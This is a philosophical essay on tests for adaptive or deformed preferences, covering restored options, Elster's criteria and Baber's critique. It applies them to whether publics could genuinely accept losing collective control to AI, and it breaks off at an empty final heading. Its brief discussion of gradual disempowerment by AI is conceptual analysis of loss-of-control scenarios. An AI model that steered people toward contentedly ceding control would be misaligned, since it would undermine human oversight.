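# Tests for deformed preferences: restored options, full information and deliberation

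## What a deformed preference is and what a test has to detect

An adaptive preference is one a person forms when she comes to like an available option because her options were limited. Such preferences matter to ethics and politics because utilitarians, many economists and most defenders of democracy treat what people want as a guide to what is good for them, and some as the only guide. If people come to want whatever they can get, their contentment is weak evidence that their circumstances serve them well. A worker with one possible employer may truthfully say that she likes her job, but it is less clear that this shows the job is good for her.

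Philosophers have proposed four main tests for separating preferences of this kind that deserve full weight from those that do not. Each test checks whether the preference would survive a particular change. In the restored-options test, the missing options become available. In the full-information test, the person comes to know vividly all the relevant facts about the alternatives. In the origins test, she learns how she came to have the preference. In the deliberation test, she reasons about it carefully, alone or with others. The tester is whoever designs the test, runs it and interprets the result, and may be a person, an institution or an AI system.

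Much of the literature concerns poverty and oppression, but AI gives the tests another use. People might become content to live under automated systems that make public decisions for them, and someone would then have to judge whether they had truly accepted losing their say in those decisions.

### The fox and the grapes

The standard example is the fable of a starving fox who cannot reach the grapes high on a trellis and declares them too green to eat. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarianism. He asks why satisfying people's wants should settle questions of justice and social choice if those wants were shaped by a process that had already settled the choice. By a utilitarian count, keeping the fox from the grapes does not reduce his welfare, because he thinks them sour. But he thinks them sour because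 he is convinced that he will not get any, so anyone who defends the exclusion by pointing to his preferences is relying on something the exclusion produced.

The fox is also mistaken about the grapes. As the philosopher Richard Holton points out in the preface to the 2016 edition, the fox could have stopped wanting them, or even have formed a wish not to eat them, and his wants would then have fit the world perfectly without any false belief. Elster's complaint applies to this case too, and Holton gives two grounds for it. The first is a point of logic that a utilitarian has to answer. If wants could adapt without limit, every policy would end up satisfying them, so satisfying wants could not be a reason to choose one policy over another. The second is the intuition, which a Stoic could reject, that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

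### Adaptive and deformed preferences

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo uses a deliberately minimal definition of an adaptive preference, in which a person favours an available option and came to favour it in response to her limited options. This leaves open whether the preference is bad for her, which a definition that called adaptive preferences irrational or harmful would settle before any test began. Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad from another.

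Two conditions limit which preferences formed in hard circumstances count as adaptive. First, the narrow options must have helped cause the preference. A woman who loves the sea and would have gone to sea from anywhere might live in a village where fishing is the only trade. Her options are as narrow as her neighbours', but that does not explain what she wants, so her preference is not adaptive. Second, the preferred option must be among those available. If a prisoner longs for open country because she is locked up, her confinement caused the want, but open country is not available to her. Elster calls such wants counteradaptive.

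Deformed preferences are hard to detect because they are defined by their cause. The woman who would have gone to sea anyway and the neighbour who came to accept fishing may give the same answers to every question about their work, but they differ in their histories and in what they would want if their circumstances were different. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) describes adaptation as a response to what a person believes about her options, so someone who wrongly thinks an option is closed to her may adapt to a limit that does not exist. A person's option set therefore has to include both what she can choose and what she believes she can choose.

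A deformed preference is an adaptive preference whose origin or content weakens its claim to count. Theories disagree about what weakens it. Elster objects to the preference's origin, because the person did not set the end for herself. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen object to its content, because adapted wants can lead people away from things that are objectively good for them. Neither objection implies that all adaptation deforms preferences. Nussbaum gives the example, repeated in Hugh Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), of a child who wanted to fly and grew up to accept that people cannot. That acceptance is an adaptive preference, and the adult is better off for having it.

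### Five states behind "I am content with this"

A survey records a sentence. At least five different states of mind can lie behind it, and they call for different treatment.

People may state preferences they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes it as choosing to express in public a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. Researchers have measured it in China with list experiments, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some respondents get a list that includes the sensitive statement and others get one without it, so the difference between the two averages estimates how many agree with it. According to USC Dornsife, direct questions overstate support for the Chinese Communist Party by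 up to 28.5 percentage points. Nicholson and Huang used the same method and found overreporting of trust in local government and of support for removing the presidential term limit, but they confirmed that a majority of respondents trusted the central government even after allowing for overreporting. A tester who has filtered out insincere answers may therefore still find that most people are content, and not yet know why.

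The speaker may be sincere but ignorant. She likes the arrangement because she has never heard of a better one, or has a false picture of how it works. She may also be confident that she understands it when she doesn't. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, in which 82% of people who used AI every day said they understood the basics of how it works, but on average they judged 49% of twelve statements about it correctly. Unlike an adapted preference, a preference based on ignorance will change once the person hears the facts. Ignorance and adaptation often occur together, because people with few options have few chances to learn about others.

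In the third state, the speaker has adapted. She may know well what the alternatives are like, and she sincerely ranks them lower, but she does so because they were closed to her. Breakey shows that several different processes are called adaptation. The fox in the fable changes his belief about the grapes. Another person stops wanting the object without believing anything false about it. A third develops a habit of distaste, but the old want survives and can resurface as soon as the object is within reach.

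Breakey separates all of these from resignation, in which the person still wants the thing but has stopped treating her own wants as a reason for anyone to act. A questionnaire could easily record resignation as contentment. The distinction may matter a good deal for lost control. Breakey suggests that people faced with widespread powerlessness fall into learned helplessness rather than adapting as they do to other grim circumstances. This would hint that some control over one's life is a need, which people cannot adjust away as they might a want. If so, much apparent contentment among the powerless would be resignation. The suggestion is tentative, however, and it concerns people who find that nothing they do improves their situation. A comfortable citizen who no longer votes on zoning is in a much milder condition and may adapt to it without trouble.

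Character planning is the fourth state: the speaker has deliberately and knowingly shaped her wants to fit what is possible. The Stoics made a discipline of it. Colburn collects from Elster some outward signs that distinguish it from adaptation. People who adapt tend to run down what they cannot have, and to overshoot, turning against it more than their situation requires. People who plan tend to build up what they can have, and can match their wants to their possibilities exactly. These are tendencies, useful to a tester but far from decisive. The border itself is blurred, as Breakey's homelier cases bring out: somebody who burns old photographs, or tells herself to make the best of it, is consciously working on her wants without being much of a Stoic. Nor can consciousness alone mark the border. Colburn observes that hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a desire for food or sleep, and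 nobody thinks worse of those desires for that. (His own proposal turns on influences that work only while they stay hidden.)

Finally, the speaker may approve of the arrangement on its merits. She has compared it with the alternatives, or would give sound reasons for it if asked, and those reasons do not depend on the alternatives being unavailable. Her options may still be very narrow, but that is not why she approves.

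A test for deformed preferences should flag the third of these states, adaptation, at least where it weakens the preference's claim, and should pass character planning and approval on the merits. Insincerity and ignorance also make contentment unreliable evidence, but anonymity can address the first and information the second. A tester who skips these remedies may mistake a frightened or uninformed person for an adapted one. Someone who thinks preferences are deformed because of their content might also flag a carefully planned preference if it kept the person from something she needs.

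Any test will make two kinds of error. A false alarm flags a sound preference as deformed, and a miss passes a deformed one. False alarms insult people who know their own minds and give officials an excuse to overrule them. Misses allow an exclusion to continue because people consent to it, even though the exclusion produced that consent. A tester can always reduce one kind of error by tolerating more of the other, so how strict to be is partly a moral choice. Mixed cases make that choice harder, since a person may be content partly because they approve of their situation and partly because they are making do.

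### Hypothetical and actual tests

Each of the four tests can be hypothetical or actual. To find out whether the fox really dislikes grapes, a tester can run a hypothetical test by predicting what he would do if the vine hung lower, based on what she knows of foxes, his past meals and how hungry he is. She can run an actual test by lowering the vine and watching. Similarly, she can guess what a person would think if they knew more, or she can inform them and ask again. Elster's criterion, that a merely adapted want reverses when the option returns, can also be used either to predict what someone would want or to restore the option and see.

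Hypothetical tests take few resources, leave people's lives alone, and can cover conditions that no one could arrange, such as complete knowledge. Their weakness is that the answer comes from the tester's model of the person, or from the person's own guess about herself, which she makes while still in the situation suspected of deforming her preferences. An actual test replaces the guess with an observation, but it takes more resources and may be impossible or wrong to carry out. Changing someone's situation can also change her, so the preference the tester observes afterwards may be a new one that gives no evidence about the old one.

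What people say they would accept can differ widely from what they actually accept, as with AI in politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of a decision-making model that gave AI a quarter of the weight and politicians the rest. It contrasts this with AI representatives put forward in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan, which attracted more press coverage than votes. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell at later elections, with 516 votes in 2022. The comparison is loose, because a voter may like the idea of AI as a junior partner and still see no reason to elect a novelty candidate. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about using survey answers to predict what people will accept when they face the actual choice.

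### Collective control and the acceptance of its loss

Collective control is a group's capacity to make and revise the decisions that govern it. The idea draws on *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to choose goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to reach them reliably. Groups, like individuals, can have or lose this control. It also comes in levels, so a population may lose its say over land use but keep it over schools.

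A group can delegate work without losing control. A town that hires a manager, for example, stays in control if it can instruct and dismiss the manager. It loses control when it can no longer reset the goals, even if the streets stay clean and the books balance, because it then has the "getting" without the "setting". The clause about foregone conclusions also applies to adaptation. If a public's wants adapt to whatever a system decides, the public will always get what it wants, but on this definition it will not be in control, because its wants were never at risk of going unfulfilled.

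Accepting the loss of collective control therefore means sincerely preferring, with the loss in view, that the group not have this capacity. Being pleased with the service is not enough, since a resident who praises the bus timetable may have no opinion about who should set it. The preference is weighty because whoever holds it also accepts that if people later change their minds, they may have no way to act on the change. The loss could also be gradual. Chin and colleagues summarise work by Kulveit and others on a scenario in which small steps of AI disruption leave people unable to meaningfully influence outcomes. A slow loss would give people's wants time to adjust at every step.

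### What people say now

It is still mostly a prediction that people will lose control to AI and contentedly accept it. Most people in the 2025 and 2026 surveys had not lost control, and most of those people did not want to.

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2025. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% in the same survey opposed any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country. The Rutgers survey a year later found that fewer than one in ten were willing to let AI make final decisions without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority, though it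 used an online panel rather than a random sample. By October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Scepticism extends beyond the United States. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* describes most people in its 2025 trust survey as sceptical of government agencies' use of AI.

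One poll's result differs sharply from these. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. Forty-one per cent would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over the majority of public policy decisions; 49% would oppose it. The Heartland Institute, an advocacy group that regards the result as a danger to liberty, sponsored the poll. The question, as The Washington Times (2025) prints it, begins "If AI continues to improve", so respondents were judging an imagined, better system. But 41% is too many to attribute to wording alone. The Institute's explanation is that young voters think existing institutions have failed them, and people who see no working alternative are in the position in which adaptive preferences form.

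The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs international consultations on AI, asked about this more closely in its ninth Global Dialogue. The 1,103 participants, from 69 countries, were recruited online, mostly young, and not representative of their countries. Asked how they would most like community decisions handled, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them and 8.4% a human doing so, while 49.7% chose an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Most of that group must therefore have preferred that AI not decide for them. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of participants still said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

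Those answers suggest that many people care about setting the rules as well as getting good ones. But 48.7% of respondents said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing. The Project suspects that attitudes to delegation may shift over time, and that surrender could become the default. If that happens, the present figures will be a useful record of what people wanted before they had anything to adapt to.

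### An invented city

In an invented case, a city gave its budget and planning to an AI system ten years ago and abolished the elected council. Researchers now survey 1,000 residents, of whom 800 prefer to keep the arrangement and 200 want the council back.

The residents have lost collective control over two large areas of public decision-making, though they keep it elsewhere, for instance in national elections. We cannot tell from the count of 800 how many of them fear that the system will see their answers, how many have no idea what it decides, and how many have got used to it. Some may have resolved years ago to stop minding. Others may have compared ten years of the system's budgets with the council's and judged the system better. The 200 need scrutiny as well, since a person can miss a council out of nostalgia, or want it because she cannot have it. The length of time also matters,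 because if the voting age was eighteen, no resident now under twenty-eight has ever voted in a council election there.

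## The restored-options test: would the preference persist if the lost options came back?

The most direct way to check whether narrow options produced a preference is to widen the options and see whether the preference persists. Suppose a person prefers x to everything else in her option set S, which lacks some option y that she lost or never had. The tester adds y, making the set S ∪ {y}, and finds out whether she still prefers x. If she does, her preference passes the test. If she now prefers y, it fails, and the tester has some reason to think that she liked x because y was missing.

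The tester first has to decide exactly what to restore. Options come with drawbacks, and a person may rank the same option differently when its drawbacks change. A woman in a fishing village might turn down a job in the city if it meant leaving her mother alone, but accept it if her mother could come too. Both answers are honest, but only the second shows how she compares the city job with work in the village.

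### Restoring an option now and never having lost it

The question "would she still prefer x if she had y?" has two easily confused readings. In the restore-now version, her past stays the same and y becomes available today. In the never-lost version, the tester imagines that y was always available and asks what she would have come to prefer.

The restore-now and never-lost versions of the test can give different results for the same preference. Suppose a stonemason would have become a lawyer but had no way into the profession, took up masonry instead and has come to value it. If a law school offered the mason a place today, the mason would turn it down, so the preference for masonry passes the restore-now version. But if law had been open from the start, the mason would have practised and preferred it, so the preference fails the never-lost version.

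Which version matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A friend advising the mason today should care about the restore-now version, because the mason would lose a valued way of life by switching. Someone judging the rules that kept people like the mason out of law should care about the never-lost version, since the mason's present contentment is no evidence that those rules did no harm. (This fits the claim by Terlazzo that a preference can be bad for a person before it forms and good for her afterwards.)

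The two versions together allow four results.

| Her choice if y returns today | Her choice if she had never lost y | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | The woman who would have gone to sea from anywhere |
| x | y | The stonemason |
| y | y | The fox, who eats the grapes once he can reach them |
| y | x | A reader who buys a book because it used to be illegal, and would otherwise have ignored it |

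The test could give a false alarm for the reader in the last row, who drops x as soon as y returns. This looks like a failed test, but the absence of y did not cause the old preference for x. The reader's want is counteradaptive, like the prisoner's longing for open country.

Researchers can actually run the restore-now version, but they can't rerun a person's past, so the never-lost version needs a comparison with a similar person or population that had y throughout. The less similar they are, the less reliable the result.

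### Elster's two criteria

In *Sour grapes*, Elster looks for outward signs that a want is not adaptive, starting with freedom. If someone wants to do x and is free both to do it and not to do it, her want "cannot be shaped by necessity". She also has to know that she is free, since people adapt to what they believe about their options. Elster claims only that this criterion rules out adaptation. A want that meets it may still not be fully her own, because some other disreputable process may have produced it.

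He adds a weaker sign, which a tester can look for without restoring any options. If a person wants to do many things she is not free to do, her wants evidently do not follow her options in general, and this is some reason to trust her when she says she likes the options she has. Suppose two women both say they like fishing. If one also complains that the village has no doctor or library, while the other can think of nothing she would change, the second is more likely to have adapted her preferences to her options.

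The stonemason case shows a gap in the freedom criterion. When the law school makes its offer, the mason wants to cut stone and is free to do so or not. Elster's argument implies that necessity cannot have shaped this want, but it did, years earlier. The criterion works for wants that form while a person is free and for wants that disappear along with the limits that caused them. It fails to rule out entrenched preferences, which adapted to limits and then outlasted them.

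Elster's other criterion is meant to separate adaptation, which is reversible, from learning, which for the most part is not. In an example he takes from Sen, a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city. Elster supposes that the labourer moves and afterwards prefers city life. The labourer may have learned what the city has to offer, or he may simply have got used to it. Sending him back would help to show which. If he had learned something, he would keep that knowledge and go on preferring the city. If he had only got used to the city, he would in time get used to the countryside again.

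Elster does not treat this test as conclusive. An addict's preferences are also hard to reverse, though addiction is not a kind of learning, and people can lose what they have learned. He thinks the preferences of someone who knows both ways of life deserve more weight than those of someone who knows only one, and he considers a policy of systematic experiment that would let people try the alternatives without committing themselves. The drawback he sees is that people raised in the countryside every second year would be better informed when choosing between town and country but would have "less substance as persons".

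He also tentatively proposes a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two option sets, and write x P₁ y for "a person prefers x to y when her options are S₁" and x P₂ y for the same when they are S₂. Her preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair of options for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. When her options change, a strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but no strict preference may reverse. When the fox gives up on grapes, he has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries.

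In Elster's grimmer example, a free person would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where being a free civilian is no longer possible, the same person ranks being a guard first, a free civilian second and a prisoner last. This reverses the order of civilian and guard, which violates the condition. A prisoner who became indifferent between freedom and captivity, but still ranked both above being a guard, would satisfy it, and Elster regards this as true Stoic self-mastery.

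These criteria can disagree. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, shows this with Elster's account of the Industrial Revolution. Elster supposes that people in pre-industrial Britain would have ranked their way of life above both industrial society and a fairer version of it. After industrialisation, they rank the fairer version first, their actual society second and the old life last. Elster treats their wanting something out of reach as a sign that they have been released from adaptation. But they have also reversed their ranking of the old life and the new one, which his condition forbids. Elster expected the condition to have few applications, because few people deliberately plan their characters. A tester should treat a violation as a reason to look further, since by Elster's account these people gained autonomy.

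Mongin's other, more fundamental objection is that the criteria require people to rank things they have never had. A shopper can rank goods she cannot afford, because she knows roughly what they are, but a pre-industrial villager would need "a premonition of the society to come". The restored-options test has the same problem whenever y is unfamiliar. A person who turns down something she has never known may do so because she doesn't know what it is like, so the tester will have to inform her before her answer means much.

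### When the preference persists

A person who keeps x after y returns may do so because she can compare the two and thinks x is better. But an entrenched preference would produce the same result, as would two other causes that have little to do with what she values.

One problem is that a restored option may be worse than the one that was lost. A law school place offered to a stonemason at fifty is less attractive than the one the mason missed at eighteen, because it comes with years of study, lost wages and a late start. Refusing it may not show that the mason prefers masonry to law. The tester can check by varying the terms, for instance by asking what the mason would do if retraining were short and free.

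A person may also decline a restored option because she doubts that it has really come back. The philosopher H. E. Baber (2017) makes this point in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, in a footnote to an argument about poor women in India and elsewhere. Baber observes that people who have always lived badly may not readily take up a new opportunity, because experience has taught them that such schemes fail. Baber suspects the same of Americans who ask for coal-mining jobs when politicians talk of green ones. Waiting helps to address this problem. If a woman's neighbours take up the offer and do well, and she still declines, her refusal is better evidence of her preference than it was on the first day.

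Telling approval from entrenchment is harder, because the entrenched person may sincerely give good reasons for her choice. The never-lost version helps by comparing her and her neighbours with similar people who have had both x and y throughout their lives. If those people choose x about as often, the absence of y probably did not produce her preference. If they mostly choose y, it probably did. But this evidence is about groups, so she could still be an exception.

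A preference formed in captivity can also persist after release. In 1973 a robber and his accomplice held bank employees hostage in a vault in Stockholm. As Baber retells it, the hostages grew attached to their captors, and one of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the men. Some of the hostages kept defending their captors after being freed, and Ehnmark's family became friends with the family of one of the captors. The hostages' attachment survived the return of every option they had lost, so it passes the restore-now version of the test. It surely fails the never-lost version, since the bank clerks would not have felt this way about bank robbers if they had never been hostages.

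### When the preference switches

Elster and Baber disagree about what it shows when someone switches to a lost option once it comes back. Suppose the fox rejects the grapes while they are out of reach but eats them once he can reach them. Elster takes the switch as the mark of an adaptive preference. Baber thinks it shows that the fox preferred the grapes all along, so his preferences never adapted.

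The argument depends on Baber's distinction between preference and desire. A desire is a felt craving that turns to frustration when unmet. A preference for y over x is a disposition to choose y over x after due deliberation and with the relevant information. People can lack a craving for something they would choose, and they can be wrong about what they would choose. Baber, as a dieter, has stopped craving bread and cheese and walks straight to the vegetables, but still prefers cheese and would go back to it tomorrow if it were not fattening. The fox has likewise talked himself out of a craving, which spares him some frustration, but he would be better off with the grapes.

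Baber rereads several of Nussbaum's best-known cases in this way. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, and she did not protest. Nussbaum took this as a sign that she had no sense of being wronged. Baber thinks that she had judged her chances correctly, saw no use in getting upset, and would have taken a better job at once. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she expected to be homeless if she left. She left when she found that her family would take her in. Women in a village in Andhra Pradesh lived without clean water and did not complain until a government programme arrived. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thinks that the programme challenged entrenched preferences. On Baber's reading, the women had learned that improvement was possible and asked for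 what they already preferred.

If Baber is right, the usual reading of the test is backwards. People who switch had sound preferences from the start and lacked only options or information. Only people who still prefer x after y returns, as the Stockholm hostages did, can have had their preferences changed by their circumstances, and Baber thinks such people are rare.

Part of this disagreement is verbal. Elster and Baber can agree about everything the fox does and feels, yet differ over whether to call his sour phase a change of preference. They also agree on the practical question that started the debate, since both deny that the fox's contentment is a reason to keep the grapes from him. Their disagreement matters for how we regard the people concerned. Someone who thinks Jayamma's preferences are damaged may try to repair them, while someone who thinks she is making the best of bad options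 will try to improve those options.

The argument's weak point is that it infers what a person preferred before from what she chooses after y returns, which is safe only if the return of y did not change her preferences. Sen's labourer might come to prefer the city after living there, and the countryside after living there again, in which case it would be odd to say that he had preferred either one all along. The timing of a change can help show whether the preference was already there. Vasanti left when she learned that she had somewhere to go, before she had experienced the new life, and this fits Baber's account well. The case of the women of Andhra Pradesh is less clear, because they changed after a campaign designed to change their minds. Baber finds it unlikely that they would have said beforehand that they disliked clean water. That is plausible, but nobody reports having asked them,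 and Baber criticises Nussbaum for speculating about what such women think.

A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking the person, before restoring y, whether she would take it if she could. If she says yes and then takes it, she had settled for x without coming to prefer it. If she says no but then takes it, she either adapted to the absence of y or misjudged herself, and the disagreement between Elster and Baber remains.

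### Taking away the power instead of adding the option

In politics, options are often missing because somebody excludes them, and whoever does so may also influence what people want. The political theorist Steven Lukes built an account of power around this possibility, which he restates in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. In his account, the powerful can defeat other people's opposition, or they can control the agenda so that the opposition never gets a hearing. They can also shape people's desires and beliefs so that they want what is against their interests, and no opposition arises.

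Power of this last kind is hard to observe because everyone seems to agree. Lukes therefore infers it from what he calls a relevant counterfactual, that without the exercise of that power, the people subject to it would have thought and acted differently, in line with their real interests. This resembles the never-lost version of the test, since the tester imagines the situation without the power that closed off an option and asks what people would then have wanted.

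Lukes's early illustration was air pollution in American cities, some of which were much slower than others to take up the issue. He thought it obvious that informed citizens would prefer not to be poisoned, provided that clean air did not mean more unemployment. That proviso matters because in a town with one large employer, clean air may mean lost jobs, and a resident who says nothing about the smoke may know exactly what she wants. A tester can learn from the counterfactual whether power has shaped her wants only if it specifies what happens to her job.

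The tester also has to know whose power to take away. Lukes reserves the word "power" for agents, meaning people or organisations that could have acted differently, though he includes those who do harm unintentionally or through inaction. Hayward replies that many serious constraints were not created by any such agent. Housing markets in older American cities disadvantage poor and black residents partly through discrimination by identifiable landlords and officials, and partly through the combined effect of many people's separate decisions. If Hayward is right that the analysis should include such constraints, the tester cannot always construct her counterfactual by removing one actor. She would have to imagine a differently organised city, and her guesses about what people there would want would be less precise.

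In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa looked for real events that supplied the counterfactual. He studied a coal-mining valley in Appalachia where people had long put up with severe inequality, and he paid particular attention to moments when the power over them weakened. If people start making demands soon after such a moment, that power probably contributed to their earlier silence. This method is better than guesswork because it relies on what people did, but it does not by itself show that their wants had adapted. Miners who feared losing their homes would also stay silent under a strong company and speak up under a weak one, even if their wants had never changed.

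Alan Bradshaw had raised a more basic objection in a 1976 critique of Lukes. Removing one power may leave people under another. If miners escape a coal company's influence and come under a union's, their new demands show what they want under the union, which may not be what they would want if nobody were influencing them. There may be no condition free of influence to observe. Bradshaw's point is sound, but the counterfactual can still show that the company affected what the miners wanted, if their wants changed when its power weakened and nothing else changed. It cannot show that the later wants are the real ones without some further reason to trust them.

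### What happens when people lose an option

The experimental evidence closest to this test concerns losing options, and it suggests that people's attitudes depend on whether the loss is final. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) began with two lines of research that made opposite predictions about how people respond to a new restriction. One predicted that people come to think well of it, and the other that they resent it and want the forbidden thing more than before, a response psychologists call reactance. They suspected that people come to accept a restriction that is certain and permanent, but resent one they might still escape.

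In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that, according to experts, lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. Another group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, with a standardised effect of 0.26. Those told it was merely likely viewed them less favourably, with an effect of −0.18 that fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects appeared only among frequent drivers, for whom they were 0.41 and −0.40.

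The second study addressed a rival explanation, that people infer a law is sensible if it is certain to pass and doubtful if officials might reject it. The 258 American participants read about a ban on using a phone while driving, half of them about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. The hints about whether the ban was sensible were the same for both countries, but only an American ban would affect the participants. Those who read that an American ban was certain attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel than those who read the same about India. When officials had even a small chance of rejecting the ban, the difference reversed. Laurin explained the reasoning in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*: if nothing can be done about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up", but if there is a chance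 of beating it, wanting the thing more helps a person to fight.

The comparison with the control groups approximates the never-lost version, because those participants had no reason to think they were losing anything. The comparison between certain and uncertain bans comes closer to the restore-now version, but in a weak form, because y is only possibly available. Participants who thought they might keep the option valued it more than participants who had never heard of a threat to it. A tester who tells people that a lost option might return could therefore raise their desire for it above its original level, and wrongly conclude that their earlier contentment was a product of the loss.

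It is uncertain how far this carries over to real losses. The groups were small, with about 25 people in each condition of the first study and 32 in the second, and they were reacting to a few lines about a minor traffic law. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalise every restriction that was certain to take effect, such as a government suddenly announcing that it would arrange all marriages. They also suggest that citizens rationalise a regime while it seems permanent and turn against it when they see similar regimes fall, as was happening in the Middle East at the time. They offer no data on this, but it matters for Gaventa's method because some of the new demands people make when power weakens may be reactance.

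Laurin later looked for the effect outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, of people's attitudes to a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case people rationalised the new situation more in the days after it began than in the days before.

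This reverses the restored-options test, because the tester watches people lose an option and uses their earlier attitudes as a stand-in for what they would have thought had they kept it. People can hardly learn how a policy works out in a few days, so the shift probably doesn't come mostly from learning. The comparison may understate the change, because people also rationalise what they expect to happen and so had probably begun to adjust before the first survey. It is less clear that their preferences changed. Laurin speaks of people "twisting our perceptions" in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, and Elster distinguishes a changed view of the facts from a changed ranking of the options. A San Franciscan who decides that bottled water was never very convenient has done something closer to changing their view of the facts.

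### What happens when an option comes back

Evidence on restoration comes from countries that changed their political systems, and it covers years and generations instead of days. In *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015) asked whether people support democracy more the longer they have lived in one. They used 380,000 individual observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They compared people in the same country and the same year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy, because long-established democracies differ from new ones in many other ways. Older citizens, for instance, may have lived through an earlier democratic period that younger ones missed.

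Support did rise with time, and about 8.5 more years of democratic experience made as much difference as having a secondary education instead of only a primary one. In a country that has just regained elections, the result of the restore-now version therefore depends on when the survey is done. A survey in the first year may find lukewarm support for y among people who will value it a decade later, and a tester who relies on that survey alone will pass a preference that was already changing.

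Waiting longer does not give her a neutral answer either. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time* reports Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln's view that people come to accept whatever political system they live under, and that autocracies also gain support with time. Some of the support expressed under an autocracy may be fear, but if any of it is sincere, familiarity explains part of the support for both democracy and autocracy. Elster described the resulting problem for utilitarians who use only people's rankings. If living in either of two situations, x or y, leads people to prefer it, then x is better by the preferences people have in x, y is better by the preferences they have in y, and the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other.

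The division of Germany comes closest to running both versions of the test at once. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) treated the division as an experiment, because East Germans did not end up under communism by wanting it more than West Germans did. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived with heavy state intervention and extensive redistribution. The economists compared what people from the two parts of the country wanted from the state after reunification.

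Long experience of communism made East Germans favour redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, although it could have turned them against the state. Their economic circumstances did not account for the difference, which was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. The gap was closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

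West Germans stand in here for East Germans who had never lost the alternative, assuming the two populations were similar before the country was divided. West Germans wanted less from the state, so the East German preference fails the never-lost version. It largely passes the restore-now version, because it survived the arrival of a market economy, though it weakened over the years. The stonemason's preference showed the same pattern. But the test's definition requires only adding an option to people's lists, and reunification moved everyone into the new system, whether they had chosen it or not. A preference that shifts after such a move may be a response to the new surroundings.

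The East German preference may also be less suspect than it looks. East Germans had lived under two systems, and Elster would give more weight to the preferences of people who know both. West Germans had lived under only one and had presumably got used to it. Some East Germans may also have learned things about job security or public services that West Germans had no chance to learn. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions a less flattering possibility, indoctrination, such as school lessons on the virtues of communism. The survey results fit all of these explanations, so a tester would have to find out how the preferences formed to choose between them.

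Later data suggest that the preference is more durable than the first estimates implied. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) finds that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed significantly. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents pass the preference on. They never lived under the old limits, so they did not adapt to them in the ordinary sense, but they might well want something different if their parents had lived elsewhere. Elster's reversibility criterion is of little use here because it would count a preference as learned if it persists after the old situation ends, and upbringing can evidently make a preference persist too.

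### The city

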